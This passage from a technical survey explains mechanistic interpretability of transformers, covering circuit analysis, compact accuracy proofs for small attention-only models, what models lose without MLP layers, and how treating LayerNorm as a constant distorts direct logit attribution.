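The lack of MLP layers helped less here than in the two-layer models, because Heimersheim and Janiak relied on patching and attention patterns instead of multiplying out the weights. Path expansion also becomes unwieldy with depth. With 12 heads per layer, as in the 2021 models, the logits expand into 169 terms for two layers and 28,561 for four.

Patching also works in models with MLP layers. Hanna, Liu and Variengien used it to study how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and traced the comparison of years to late MLP layers. Most of the docstring circuit moves information between positions, which only attention heads can do, so Heimersheim and Janiak could probably have found much of it the same way in a model with MLP layers.

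The lack of MLP layers did shorten the search, because every effect had to come from an attention head. It also made the end of the circuit easy to interpret, since the outputs of heads 3.0 and 3.6 go to the logits with only the final LayerNorm in between. With MLP layers, the researchers would also have had to check what those layers did to the information at each position before another head moved it.

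Heimersheim and Janiak reported "some initial success" in finding similar circuits in three- and four-layer models with MLPs, but named no heads and gave no figures. They also found that three-layer models with MLPs can do the task, although the three-layer attention-only model can't. The longest chains in the circuit have only three heads, so depth alone doesn't explain that failure. They considered the failure a coincidence and expected a wider three-layer model to succeed. Nanda suggested that the small model may have lacked data or capacity.

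The most similar well-documented circuit is in GPT-2 Small, a model with MLP layers. It performs indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the name that occurs only once. The circuit ends with "name mover" heads, which copy a name to the end of the text much as the argument mover heads copy an argument. But the docstring circuit looks up the argument that comes next, while GPT-2's circuit suppresses the repeated name, which is closer to ruling out arguments already described.

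## Proving how accurate a one-layer attention-only model is

The checks on circuits described so far all run a model on a sample of inputs, so they can't rule out that it behaves differently on the rest. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead used an account of a model's mechanism to prove a minimum accuracy over every possible input, and measured how much work this saved compared with running the model on all of them. This gives "tractable" a definite meaning: the account has to shorten the proof without making the guaranteed accuracy too low to be useful.

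### Models that find the largest number

Each model reads a short list of whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one attention layer with a single head, a residual stream of 32 numbers, and no MLP layers or biases. The model's equations also contain no LayerNorm, and Gross and colleagues leave both MLPs and LayerNorm to future work. Unlike the models of Elhage and colleagues, these add a learned position vector to each embedding, so the residual stream contains position information. Each model has about 8,300 weights.

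They trained 151 models, each from a different random seed, on lists of four numbers, and another 604 on lists of five, ten or twenty. There are 64⁴ possible lists of four, or about 16.8 million, and each of the 151 models was trained on less than 2.5% of them. Their average accuracy over all possible lists of four was 99.92%.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4, almost regardless of which number comes last in the list, where the model makes its prediction. In the list 12, 38, 40, 5, the head gives about 92% of its attention to 40 and nearly all the rest to 38. The OV circuit then raises the logit of 40 most. Copying is unreliable for the smallest six or seven numbers, but this matters only when the list contains no larger ones, which happens in about 0.01% of lists. Positions and the direct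 path have little effect.

### What the proofs consist of

Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem, written by hand, that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any model with this architecture. The second is a record of that calculation on one model's weights. The theorem is short and the same for every model, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

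Proving that a model's accuracy is at least 0% needs no calculation. Running the model on every list gives its exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations. Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies, nearly all of which lie between these two extremes. A proof has to assume that any unexplained part of the model takes its worst possible value, whereas an ablation might replace that part with its average.

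The theorems assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round their results. Gross and colleagues left rounding error to future work, so the guarantees don't yet strictly cover the software that runs the model.

### Counting lists without running them

Take one wrong answer and ask how far its logit is ahead of the right answer's. For each number i in the list, let wᵢ be its attention before normalisation (the exponential of its score), and let vᵢ be how much more it favours the wrong answer than the right one when the head attends to it. The head's contribution is

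lead = Σ wᵢ·vᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The direct path adds an amount that depends only on the last number and the two answers. If the total is negative for every wrong answer, the model is right.

Suppose the largest number has w = 10 and v = −20. Two other places in the list can each hold x, with w = 1 and v = 30, or y, with w = 2 and v = 10. If we leave out the last number for simplicity, the lead is

- two copies of x: (−200 + 60)/12 = −11.7
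- two copies of y: (−200 + 40)/14 = −11.4
- one of each: (−200 + 50)/13 = −11.5

The ratio for the mixed list always falls between the ratios for the other two, because its numerator and denominator are the averages of theirs. So if the model is right with two copies of x and with two copies of y, it must also be right with one of each. Gross and colleagues proved this for longer lists too, and showed how a single check can cover every order of the numbers by assuming the worst-case effects of position.

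The number of checks now grows much more slowly than the number of lists. For example, some lists of four end in 1 and contain a single 3 as their largest number. The 3 can be in any of three places, and each of the two remaining places can hold 0, 1 or 2, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 such lists. The proof covers them with three checks, one for both remaining places holding 0, one for both holding 1, and one for both holding 2. If all three checks succeed, the proof counts all 27 lists as correct. If the check for 2 fails, it counts only the 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 lists without a 2 as correct. It counts the other 15 as wrong, although the model may get many of them right.

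The saving grows with the largest number in the list. If that number is 63 instead of 3, 63 checks cover 11,907 lists. For all lists of four numbers, about 179,000 checks replace 16.8 million runs of the model. Each check also takes much less computation than a run, because the calculation multiplies out the QK, OV and direct-path tables once and then looks values up.

Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because it goes through combinations of three numbers (the largest, the last and one other). It guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3% with about 34 million operations, roughly four million times fewer than running the model on every list. It also works for lists of twenty numbers, where running the model on every list would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. For these lists, it guarantees an accuracy of at least 88.4% in under two minutes.

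### Shorter proofs guarantee less

The cubic proof uses little of the account beyond the division into tables. To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues relied on the head attending much more to larger numbers. A number four below the largest gets about 140 times less attention. Such a number might favour a wrong answer by 43 at full attention, but the reduced attention shrinks this to about 0.3. The largest number usually favours the right answer by at least 7, so it hardly matters which smaller number is present.

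A shorter proof can therefore set a minimum gap between the largest number and the others, and assume one worst case for all numbers beyond that gap instead of testing each one. It counts a list as wrong if another number falls within the gap, which happens in about 6.9% of lists. Finding good gaps can take longer than running the model on every list, but this search doesn't count towards the length of the proof, which only has to confirm that the gaps work.

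These are the averages over the 151 models for some of the strategies:

| Proof | Operations (rounded) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% (exact) |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic, with gaps | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, QK table approximated | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, QK table and direct path approximated | 2 million | 61.0% |
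| Sub-cubic, QK table approximated without multiplying out its factors | 2 million | 31.6% |

The averaging trick helps bound the sum of two quantities that depend on the same number. Suppose one is +10 for number A and −10 for number B, and the other is the reverse. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate worst cases gives −20, as if the number could be A and B at once. Moving the average of one quantity into the other before taking the worst cases removes most of this error. In the table, this doubles the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

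The approximations of the QK table save no computation at this size, though they would with a larger vocabulary. Every one of these proofs still has to multiply out the full OV table. Gross and colleagues know that this table copies, but they don't understand how it copies 64 numbers through only 32 dimensions well enough to find a shortcut.

They also tested whether a more accurate account of the model gives a better guarantee. The account treats the QK table as a single pattern in which scores rise with the size of the attended number. Among proofs that rely on this pattern, bounds were tighter for models that fit it more closely, though even in the clearest case this relationship explained only 41% of the variation between models. Across different types of proof the relationship is reversed, because a proof that relies more on the account checks less of the model directly and must use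 worst-case assumptions for whatever the account leaves out.

### Why small errors add up

The QK table is a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each one and looked at what remained. In the model they examined most closely, the product of the four remainders is a table of errors that changes the difference between any two scores by less than 1.85. Moving from one number to the next changes the score by about 7 on the same scale, so these errors are harmless.

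A short proof has to show this without multiplying the matrices, since that is the work it is meant to save. One way is to calculate the most that each remainder can stretch a vector, which is about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4 for the four remainders. Multiplying these together, and then by √2 because two scores are being compared, gives an upper limit of 43, equivalent to six steps between numbers. A quicker calculation, based on the Frobenius norms of the same matrices, gives a limit of 2,732, which is useless because the whole range from 0 to 63 corresponds to a difference of only about 440.

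Multiplying the maximum stretches assumes that each matrix receives its input in the direction it stretches most. The remainders look like random noise, so in practice these directions don't line up and the errors stay small. But nobody knows a short way to prove this for a particular set of matrices. Gross and colleagues used a more careful inequality to lower the limit to 5.7 without multiplying all four matrices. The version that multiplies none of them gave 97.

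This problem probably gets worse in larger models, where information passes through more matrices and each one can add to the overestimate. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up across layers. They suggest estimating typical errors instead of worst-case ones, but the result would no longer be guaranteed.

### Adding MLPs, LayerNorm and more layers

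The argument about mixed lists would not hold if an MLP layer followed the attention head, because the MLP's output for a mixed list need not lie between its outputs for the two unmixed lists. Suppose two ReLU neurons add ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) to a wrong answer's logit. This sum is 0 when x is 0 or 2, but 1 when x is 1. If two copies of one number give x = 0 and two copies of another give x = 2, the model can pass the checks on both unmixed lists and still fail on a mixed list that gives x = 1.

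*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) has a way to describe some MLP layers without running them on each input. If the neurons can be put in order so that neighbouring ones respond almost alike, and their output weights match the spacing between them, the layer's sum over neurons approximates an integral:

Σ wᵢ·f(a; ξᵢ) ≈ Z·∫ f(a; ξ) dξ

Here a is the input to the layer, ξᵢ is the position of neuron i in the ordering, wᵢ is its output weight, and Z is a constant. If the integral has a known formula, a proof only has to bound the difference between the sum and the integral, and this bound follows from how quickly f can change between neighbouring neurons. The method depends on a regular arrangement of neurons, which an MLP in a language model may not have.

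*Evaluating Explanations* treats compact proofs as a test for explanations found by any method. A tight bound is evidence that the explanation is accurate, and a short proof is evidence that it is simple. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied this test to networks trained to combine permutations and similar mathematical objects. For roughly half of the networks, the explanation led to tight bounds in much less time than checking every input. For others, the researchers failed to prove a useful bound and so discovered that their explanation was incomplete. However, a loose bound is weaker evidence against an explanation than a tight bound is for it, because a proof based on a correct explanation can still give a looser bound than necessary.

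LayerNorm would complicate a one-layer proof less than an MLP would. Before the attention head, each vector depends only on one number and its position, so for lists of four there are 64 × 4 = 256 possible LayerNorm scales, and a proof could calculate them all in advance. But the proof could no longer treat numbers and positions separately. A final LayerNorm divides all the logits by the same positive number, so the largest logit stays the largest unless the LayerNorm also has a bias. A second layer would be harder to handle because its LayerNorm scale depends on the first layer's output, and therefore on the whole list.

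Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) handle LayerNorm in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, but their guarantee is narrower. They start from one input and a limited set of changes to it, and calculate which internal states those changes could produce in transformer blocks with softmax and LayerNorm. This can certify, for example, that the most-attended tokens stay the same under all of those changes, but it doesn't give a minimum accuracy over all inputs.

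A second attention layer also adds its own difficulties. In the one-layer model, w and v are fixed for each number once the last number and the two answers are known. With composition, w and v for the number 38 may depend on what else is in the list, so three checks no longer cover 27 lists. The table that describes K-composition is also a product of six matrices instead of four, so errors can build up more.

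*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) applies this perspective to a network with several layers and MLPs. It uses a crosscoder, a trained approximation that represents several layers with one shared set of features. The results suggest that a small set of interactions between features may be enough to approximate the attention layers efficiently. The paper does not give a formal compact proof, partly because the OV circuit still needs to be better understood, as it did in the models that find the largest number.

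## What is lost or moved when a model has no MLPs

Leaving out the MLP layers made these analyses easier but removed most of each layer's weights. In a standard layer with a residual stream of width d, the query, key, value and output matrices hold d² weights each, or 4d² together. An MLP with 4d neurons has two matrices of 4d² weights each, so it holds 8d², or two thirds of the layer's weights. Elhage and colleagues concluded that attention-only analysis can explain even less than the remaining third of a full model, because many heads interact with the MLP layers. The MLPs' share can be higher than two thirds. In a 20-layer model from *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues, 2026), MLPs hold 80% of the weights outside the embedding.

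These figures measure how much an analyst misses by ignoring the MLPs of a full model. A model trained without MLPs is different because its attention heads can learn to make up for the missing layers. Such a model may be unable to do some things a full model does, and it may do others in different places or divide the work differently among its parts.

### Rank collapse

*Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) gives the best-known argument that attention can't work alone. A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, and averaging tends to make positions more alike. If a network does nothing else for many layers, the vectors at all positions become nearly identical and no longer distinguish the tokens. This is called rank collapse, because a matrix with identical rows has rank one.

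To measure how much the positions still differ, Dong and colleagues subtracted the single vector that best fits all of them and took the size r of what was left. They proved that after L layers

r_L ≤ c^((3^L − 1)/2)·r₀^(3^L), where c = 4βH/√d_qk

Here H is the number of heads per layer, d_qk is the length of the queries and keys, and β is an upper limit on the size of the weights. One layer turns r into at most c·r³. If c is 1 and r starts at 0.5, r is at most about 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. The cube appears because the differences between positions enter three times, through the queries, the keys and the values. As positions become more alike, they also attend in more similar ways, which speeds up the averaging.

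The theorem assumes that the network has no MLPs and no residual connections, so each layer's output replaces the stream instead of adding to it. The attention-only language models in the earlier sections all have residual connections, which change the conclusion. With residual connections, the output is a sum over paths, as in path expansion, and each path goes through one head or none at every layer. A model with six layers of 12 heads has one path that skips every layer, 72 that go through a single head, and about 3 million that go through six. The path that skips every layer carries the embeddings through unchanged, so differences between positions can survive.

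The proof for this case is weak because it shows only that some weights prevent collapse at any depth. The simplest example sets all the value weights to zero, so the network returns its input unchanged. The experiments are more informative. When Dong and colleagues removed the residual connections from BERT, Albert and XLNet, all three collapsed quickly, with or without their MLPs. In theory, MLPs can slow the collapse by stretching the remaining differences between tokens. Dong and colleagues cautioned that the MLPs might have helped more if they had retrained the networks without residual connections.

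Residual connections therefore matter most here, and the theorem doesn't show that a transformer needs MLPs. Ndubuaku and colleagues trained attention-only models with up to 48 layers and found that normalizing queries and keys before the dot product kept these deep models trainable. The role of LayerNorm is less clear. Dong and colleagues argued that it can't prevent collapse, but *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites a later study by Wu and others that found it can.

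Dong and colleagues also tested how much paths of each length contribute in small transformers trained on three tasks: memorizing labels, sorting letters and finding the outer points of a set. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65, well above chance, while long paths did little better than guessing. Similarly, virtual heads contributed little in the two-layer model of 2021. If long paths also contribute little in language models, an analyst could ignore most of the terms in a deep model's path expansion.

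### What a single position can compute

Removing MLPs does cause one definite loss, which is the ability to apply a nonlinear function to one position by itself. Ndubuaku and colleagues proved that if a text has only one token, their whole attention-only network reduces to

x_L = (I + B_L/ρ_L)·…·(I + B₁/ρ₁)·x₀

where each B is a fixed matrix and each ρ is the number by which that layer's normalization divides. Apart from these L numbers, the network is a linear map. Without normalization it would be exactly linear.

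Longer texts give the model another source of nonlinearity, because the softmax divides attention among several tokens. But each head's output, before the output matrix, is a weighted average of the value vectors at the positions it can attend to. A layer can select and mix information already in the context, but it can't apply a new nonlinear feature detector to each position as an MLP does. The lack of MLPs might therefore matter most near the start of a text, where the heads have few positions to attend to.

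### Building a neuron from an attention head

Heads can avoid this limit if they always have a second token to attend to. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, proved that one attention head can reproduce one MLP neuron with the activation function SiLU(x) = x·σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid. Rescaled versions of SiLU closely approximate ReLU and GeLU.

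The construction relies on the fact that a softmax over the scores x and 0 gives the weights σ(x) and 1 − σ(x):

1. Add a "bias token" to the text, and let every position attend only to itself and to this token.
2. Choose the QK circuit so that a position's own score is higher than the bias token's by x, the input to the neuron.
3. Make the value x at the position itself and 0 at the bias token. The weighted average is then x·σ(x).
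4. Multiply the result by the neuron's output weights and add it to the residual stream.

If x is 2, the position attends to itself with a weight of 0.88, and the head's average is 1.76. If x is −2, the weight is 0.12 and the average is −0.24, fairly close to the 0 that a ReLU would give.

This method needs one head for each neuron. GPT-3 has 96 heads per layer, and it would need another 49,152 to replace each MLP layer. Huben and Morris point out that GPT-3's MLP layers are twice as large as its attention layers by parameter count, but about 500 times as large by number of heads. They hoped that researchers could analyze these new heads with the methods used for attention-only models, but the number of components to interpret would stay the same.

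The construction also restricts attention in an unusual way. Huben and Morris showed how to build this restriction into the weights, but for GPT-2 that requires a constant of more than a billion, which would interfere with training. They also assume in their proof that LayerNorm leaves the extra entry for the bias token unchanged, which ordinary LayerNorm doesn't do.

Training is unlikely to find thousands of such heads in a model with 12 per layer. A weaker version that uses the start marker as the bias token is more plausible, since inactive heads already attend to it. But an ordinary head has only one attention weight for each position, so it would scale all 64 of its value dimensions together, whereas 64 neurons can each respond separately.

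### Where facts can be stored

Researchers often say that language models store facts in their MLP layers. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, asked whether attention can store them instead. In their task, a text contains a subject, such as "France", and a relation, such as "capital", among random noise tokens. The model has to output the answer, "Paris".

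Their constructions use a matrix as an associative memory. To link each input vector e to an output vector u, we add up the products u·eᵀ:

W = Σ u·eᵀ

Multiplying W by one of the input vectors returns its partner plus some interference from the other pairs. The interference is small because random high-dimensional vectors are nearly orthogonal. A d × d matrix can store roughly d² pairs this way, ignoring logarithmic factors.

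A one-layer transformer can then recall facts by either of two methods:

- With attention alone, the OV circuits map "France" to a mixture of all the answers about France, and "capital" to a mixture of all the capitals. Only "Paris" is in both mixtures, so it gets the highest logit.
- With an MLP, the heads copy "France" and "capital" to the final position, and the MLP maps the sum of the two vectors to "Paris".

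Both methods can reach 100% accuracy, but they need different model sizes. Suppose there are S subjects, R relations and D possible answers for each relation. Again ignoring constants and logarithms, the attention-only version needs a residual stream at least as wide as the larger of R and D, and head dimensions that sum to at least S + R. The MLP version needs about as many MLP weights as there are facts, S × R, plus enough attention to find the subject and relation tokens.

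Attention stores facts about as efficiently as an MLP if each relation has few possible answers, but real relations can have many. For example, 10,000 people and 10 relations give 100,000 facts. If each relation has 1,000 possible answers, the attention-only conditions imply about 10 million weights, compared with about 100,000 in the MLP. This estimate is for one construction, and Nichani and colleagues did not prove that every attention-only model needs that many weights.

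In models of many shapes trained on random facts, with eight possible answers per relation, the number of facts a model could store grew in proportion to its total number of parameters. For a set of 1,024 facts, attention weights could replace MLP weights while accuracy stayed close to 100%, provided there was enough attention to pick out the subject and relation. The task is artificial, but it shows that a model without MLPs may be able to learn a fact that another model stores in its MLPs.

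### Common words and copying from context

A model with both attention and MLP layers may use them for different things. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, studied what each kind of layer learns when a task involves two types of prediction. Their sequences contain a trigger character. Half the time, the token after it is a target that stays the same within a sequence but changes between sequences. Otherwise, it is a generic token that is the same in all sequences. Each sequence ends with the trigger, and the model has to predict the next token.

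A model can learn to predict the generic token from the last token alone, like "the" after "in". To predict the target, the model has to find it in the context, as an induction head does. In a trained two-layer transformer with MLPs, the second-layer head attended to targets but not to the generic token, even though both followed the trigger. The second MLP layer supplied the generic token. When Chen and colleagues removed that layer, the probability of the target rose from about 0.5 to about 0.98.

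They attribute this division to the first steps of training. Attention starts out spread evenly over the whole sequence, so the value matrix receives only a diluted signal linking the trigger to the generic token. In a simplified model with N ordinary tokens, the value matrix needed about N times as many examples as the feed-forward layer to learn this link reliably. The feed-forward layer therefore learns it first and leaves the in-context prediction to the attention head.

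Without feed-forward layers, the value matrix had to store both the generic token and the target. Chen and colleagues found that it kept them in different subspaces, with the generic token in the direction that the matrix stretches least. Removing this direction left a model that predicted the target cleanly, at least when the generic token was not too common. They proved this only for a small linear model with two possible targets, but it is a direct example of an attention weight matrix doing what an MLP does in other models.

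Chen and colleagues looked for a similar division in pretrained models by simplifying selected MLP matrices, keeping only the directions that those matrices stretch most. After "Madrid is located in", this changed the predictions of Pythia-1B as follows:

| Next word | Full model | Simplified MLP matrices |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| "Spain" | 0.079 | 0.300 |

Weakening the MLPs made the correct fact more likely, which fits poorly with the view that MLPs store facts and attention handles context. Other MLP layers may still have stored the fact, since the method changes only selected matrices. The method also doesn't improve every result. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Phi-3's accuracy rose from 56.0% to 66.1% with one worked example in the prompt. With the standard eight examples, it fell slightly, from 82.7% to 82.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from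 56.0% to 53.8%.

### Measured comparisons

Attempts to remove MLPs go back at least to 2019, when Sukhbaatar and colleagues replaced them with learned vectors that every head could attend to. That design kept most of the MLPs' capacity, so it didn't show what happens when that capacity is lost. Wang and colleagues derived an attention-only transformer from a theory in which each layer removes noise from the token vectors. They report language performance close to GPT-2's, but they designed their experiments to test the theory, not to measure how much removing MLPs hurts performance.

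Ndubuaku and colleagues at Cactus Compute measured more directly what a model loses without MLPs. They compared a 20-layer attention-only model with models that had MLPs and matched it in parameters, compute or depth. They tuned the learning rate separately for each model and trained each one on 105 billion tokens of synthetic text with many worked-out answers.

| Model | Layers | Parameters | Training compute per token | Lead over the attention-only model |
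|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-only | 20 | 24 million | 0.40 GFLOPs | – |
| With MLPs, same parameters | 4 | 24 million | 0.20 GFLOPs | 0.0055 nats |
| With MLPs, same compute | 9 | 43 million | 0.39 GFLOPs | 0.263 nats |
| With MLPs, same depth | 20 | 87 million | 0.72 GFLOPs | 0.470 nats |

With the same number of parameters, attention-only models and models with MLPs perform almost equally well, but the attention-only model is five times as deep and uses twice as much compute. At equal compute, the model with MLPs assigns about 30% more probability to the true token. Both comparisons are fair, but the second matters more to anyone with a fixed training budget.

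The figure of 0.0055 nats comes from two pairs of runs that agree closely. In a third pair, the model with MLPs became unstable late in training and ended up 0.049 nats behind. The gap at equal parameters was smaller with more training: 0.046 nats at 5 billion tokens and 0.019 at 30 billion. At 31.5 billion tokens, it stayed near 0.02 nats for models with 16 to 57 million parameters outside the embedding.

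Each training document has a question, a reasoning section and an answer. After 105 billion tokens, the attention-only model was 0.038 nats behind on the questions and slightly ahead on the other two parts. We would expect this if MLPs matter most where there is little context to use. But almost all the documents in this comparison were in the training data, so the results don't show how the models differ on new text.

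The evidence on factual recall is mixed. Ndubuaku and colleagues predicted the gap would be largest on answers that require memorized knowledge, but by the end of training the attention-only model was ahead on those too. It also did better on SciQ, a science test that provides a passage with the answer, scoring 0.742 to 0.661. On LAMBADA, which asks for a particular missing word, the model with MLPs did better after training on synthetic text, but the attention-only model did better when both were trained on educational web pages.

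The web pages produced a larger gap in loss, 0.040 nats, which was within the range of 0.02 to 0.05 that the researchers had predicted before the run. This supports their revised account, in which MLPs help with low-context predictions in general. It is weaker evidence that attention-only models are specifically worse at recalling facts. The results are little evidence about reasoning, because both designs scored at chance on the remaining benchmarks. The largest model in the comparison had only 87 million parameters.

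### What this means for reading an attention head

Ndubuaku and colleagues also tracked how the weight matrices changed during training. The query and key matrices settled within the first quarter of training, with or without MLPs. The number of directions used by the matrices that carry content kept growing for longer. Without MLPs, this growth moved to the attention output matrix, which is part of the OV circuit. That fits the constructions in which OV circuits store facts, although the study measured only how the matrix changed, not what it stored.

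An OV table from an attention-only model may therefore mix what a head copies from the context with associations that an MLP would hold in a full model. The eigenvalue test for copying could miss this because it measures only the matrix's average behavior. In the experiment with the generic token, the extra association took up one direction out of many.

Elhage and colleagues suggest that some MLP neurons and attention heads may also clear old information out of the residual stream to make room for new information. They observed neurons that write roughly the opposite of what they read, and heads that attend mainly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues. In a model without MLPs, heads would have to do all of this clearing, so an analyst might find more such heads than in an ordinary transformer.

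Heads that attend mostly to the current token are also natural candidates for MLP-like computation. Head 0.5 in the docstring model is one of them, but its attention pattern mattered so little that it seems to apply a nearly fixed linear map rather than switch on and off like a neuron. Holding the attention patterns of other heads constant would show whether they do more than that.

Some circuits in full models do run mainly through attention, which is the main reply to these worries. Every layer reads from the same residual stream, so a head can use an earlier head's output even with MLP layers in between. Elhage and colleagues found circuits in full models that involved only heads and embeddings. In large models, they also saw induction heads that used K-composition with a previous-token head, as in their small models.

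Findings from attention-only models about how heads find a token may apply to full models better than findings about what heads write, because the query and key matrices developed similarly with and without MLPs. But queries and keys can also depend on information that MLPs may have helped compute, as the pattern-matching head in the 13-billion-parameter model suggests. Findings about exact copying are the safest to generalize, because Llama-2-7b needed its token induction heads to copy nonsense tokens even with all its MLP layers in place.

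## Treating LayerNorm as a constant, and the errors this makes

Removing the MLP layers means training a new model, but researchers usually deal with LayerNorm without changing the model. They first merge its linear parts into the weights, which is exact. They then run the model on a text and treat the remaining part, the LN scale, as a constant. This makes the rest of the calculation linear but hides anything the model does by changing the scale.

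### Folding LayerNorm into the weights

Every LayerNorm in a GPT-type model comes just before matrices that read from the residual stream, such as a head's value matrix or the unembedding. If W is one of these matrices and b is its bias, the two steps together compute

W·(γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β) + b

Folding moves everything except the division by σ into W and b:

1. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying x by a fixed matrix C, which has 1 − 1/d on its diagonal and −1/d everywhere else.
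2. Multiplying by the gain γ entry by entry is the same as multiplying by a matrix with γ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
3. The bias β always adds the same vector, W·β, whatever x is, so we can add this vector to b.

The result is

(1/σ)·W′·x + b′, where W′ = W·diag(γ)·C and b′ = b + W·β

This gives exactly the same output as before for every x. For example, if x is (5, 1, −3, 1), its mean is 1, and C·x is (4, 0, −4, 0), which has a standard deviation of 2.83. Other vectors can have different standard deviations, so no fixed number can replace σ.

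Treating σ as a constant causes no error with batch normalization, because its σ is fixed once training ends. Elhage and colleagues write that it would have made their theory match their models exactly, and suggest training future models with it. But Baroni and colleagues note that batch normalization performs worse than LayerNorm in language models, because its statistics differ between training and use.

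### LayerNorm in the 2021 models

Although the equations of 2021 leave LayerNorm out, an appendix explains how to put it back. Dividing a vector by a number gives the same result before or after a matrix multiplication, so the scales can all move to the front of a path's term. A path that starts at the token in position j, goes through a first-layer head to position k and then through a second-layer head to position i contributes

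A^h₂_ik·A^h₁_kj·(W_U·W_OV^h₂·W_OV^h₁·W_E)·t_j / (σ¹_j·σ²_k·σᶠ_i)

to the logits, where the matrices already include the folded parts. The three scales belong to the first layer, the second layer and the unembedding. The direct path is divided only by σᶠ_i.

Elhage and colleagues describe this as a variable reweighting of the paths. The tables of token associations stay the same, but the weight of each depends on the text. Paths that go through different layers have different divisors, so their sizes are hard to compare. A virtual head with large entries in its table may contribute less than a single head with smaller ones.

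The scales affect attention too. If we ignore the folded biases, the score that position i gives to position j is divided by σ_i·σ_j. σ_i is the same for all source positions, so it only makes the head's attention sharper or more diffuse. But σ_j differs between source positions and can change which one gets the most attention. For example, if two source positions have scores of 6 and 5 before division and scales of 3 and 2, dividing by those scales gives 2 and 2.5, which reverses their order.

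Elhage and colleagues accounted for the first layer's LayerNorm exactly when they computed skip-trigrams in their one-layer models. Those models keep position out of the stream, so the first layer reads only token embeddings, and they could normalize each one in advance. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding, so the same method would need about 51 million scales, one for every pair of token and position.

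The main text of the 2021 paper lists ignoring layer normalization as a simplification, alongside removing the MLP layers. This may be why Baroni and colleagues mistook the paper for an example of training without LayerNorm.

### Freezing and direct logit attribution

Freezing LayerNorm means saving its scales from a normal run and using them as constants in the analysis. Each position and layer keeps its own scale, so freezing differs from replacing all the scales with one average.

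Researchers often freeze the final scale when they want to know how much a component, such as an attention head, contributes to a logit. If r is the final residual stream and c is the component's output, Baroni and colleagues define the direct effect as the change in the logits when c is taken out of the stream and nothing else is altered:

direct effect = W_U·LN(r) − W_U·LN(r − c)

This requires calculating a new scale for r − c. Direct logit attribution (DLA) is an estimate that uses the old one:

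DLA = W_U·(γ ⊙ C·c)/σ(r)

A small example shows how the two can differ. Suppose the stream is (4, 0, −4, 0), the gain is 1, and there is no bias. To read off a logit, we take the dot product of the normalized stream with (1, 0, −1, 0). We then either remove a component (2, 0, −2, 0) or add a component (0, 3, 0, −3) to the original stream:

| Stream | LN scale | Logit with the new scale | Logit with the scale frozen at 2.83 |
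|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (4, 0, −4, 0) | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Without (2, 0, −2, 0): (2, 0, −2, 0) | 1.41 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| With (0, 3, 0, −3): (4, 3, −4, −3) | 3.54 | 2.26 | 2.83 |

Removing the first component halves both the stream and the scale, so the logit doesn't change. The component's direct effect is 0, but its DLA is 1.41. The second component writes nothing in the direction of the readout, so the frozen calculation gives it no effect. But it lowers the logit by 0.57, because it increases the scale that the final LayerNorm divides the stream by.

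Both ways of counting are valid in the first case. The original stream is the sum of two equal components, each (2, 0, −2, 0). Each has a DLA of 1.41, half the logit of 2.83. Each has a direct effect of 0, because the other alone produces the same logit. DLA divides the logit among the components, while the direct effect measures how the logit changes when one of them is removed. It is a mistake to use a component's DLA as the effect of removing it.

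Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived a formula that connects the two. In the terms used here, it is

direct effect = (S/S′)·DLA − (S/S′ − 1)·logit

where S is the scale with the component and S′ the scale without it. (The logit here leaves out the constant part from LayerNorm's bias, and their own paper uses "direct effect" for what this formula calls DLA.) The second term multiplies the whole logit, which is usually much larger than any one component's contribution. Suppose the logit is 15, a head has a DLA of 0.5, and removing the head lowers the scale by about 2%, so that S/S′ is 1.02. The direct effect is then 0.51 − 0.30 = 0.21, less than half the estimate. This helps explain how DLA can be so inaccurate in practice. In GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues found an average error about half as large as the average direct effect.

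The same formula applies to the difference between two logits, where the error can be much smaller. In the docstring circuit, the right argument's logit was on average only 0.5 higher than that of the best wrong one, so a 2% change in the scale would alter the difference by about 0.01. Freezing the final LayerNorm can change how confident the prediction is after an ablation, but it can't change which token has the highest logit, except through the constant part, because the scale divides all the logits at a position by the same positive number.

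### Neurons that work through the scale

Some neurons seem to use the scale for this purpose. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a group of neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. These neurons had puzzled earlier researchers because their output weights are unusually large, yet they hardly change the logits. Training penalizes large weights, so the neurons are probably important. Stolfo and colleagues call them entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the prediction, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens. Baroni and colleagues call them confidence neurons.

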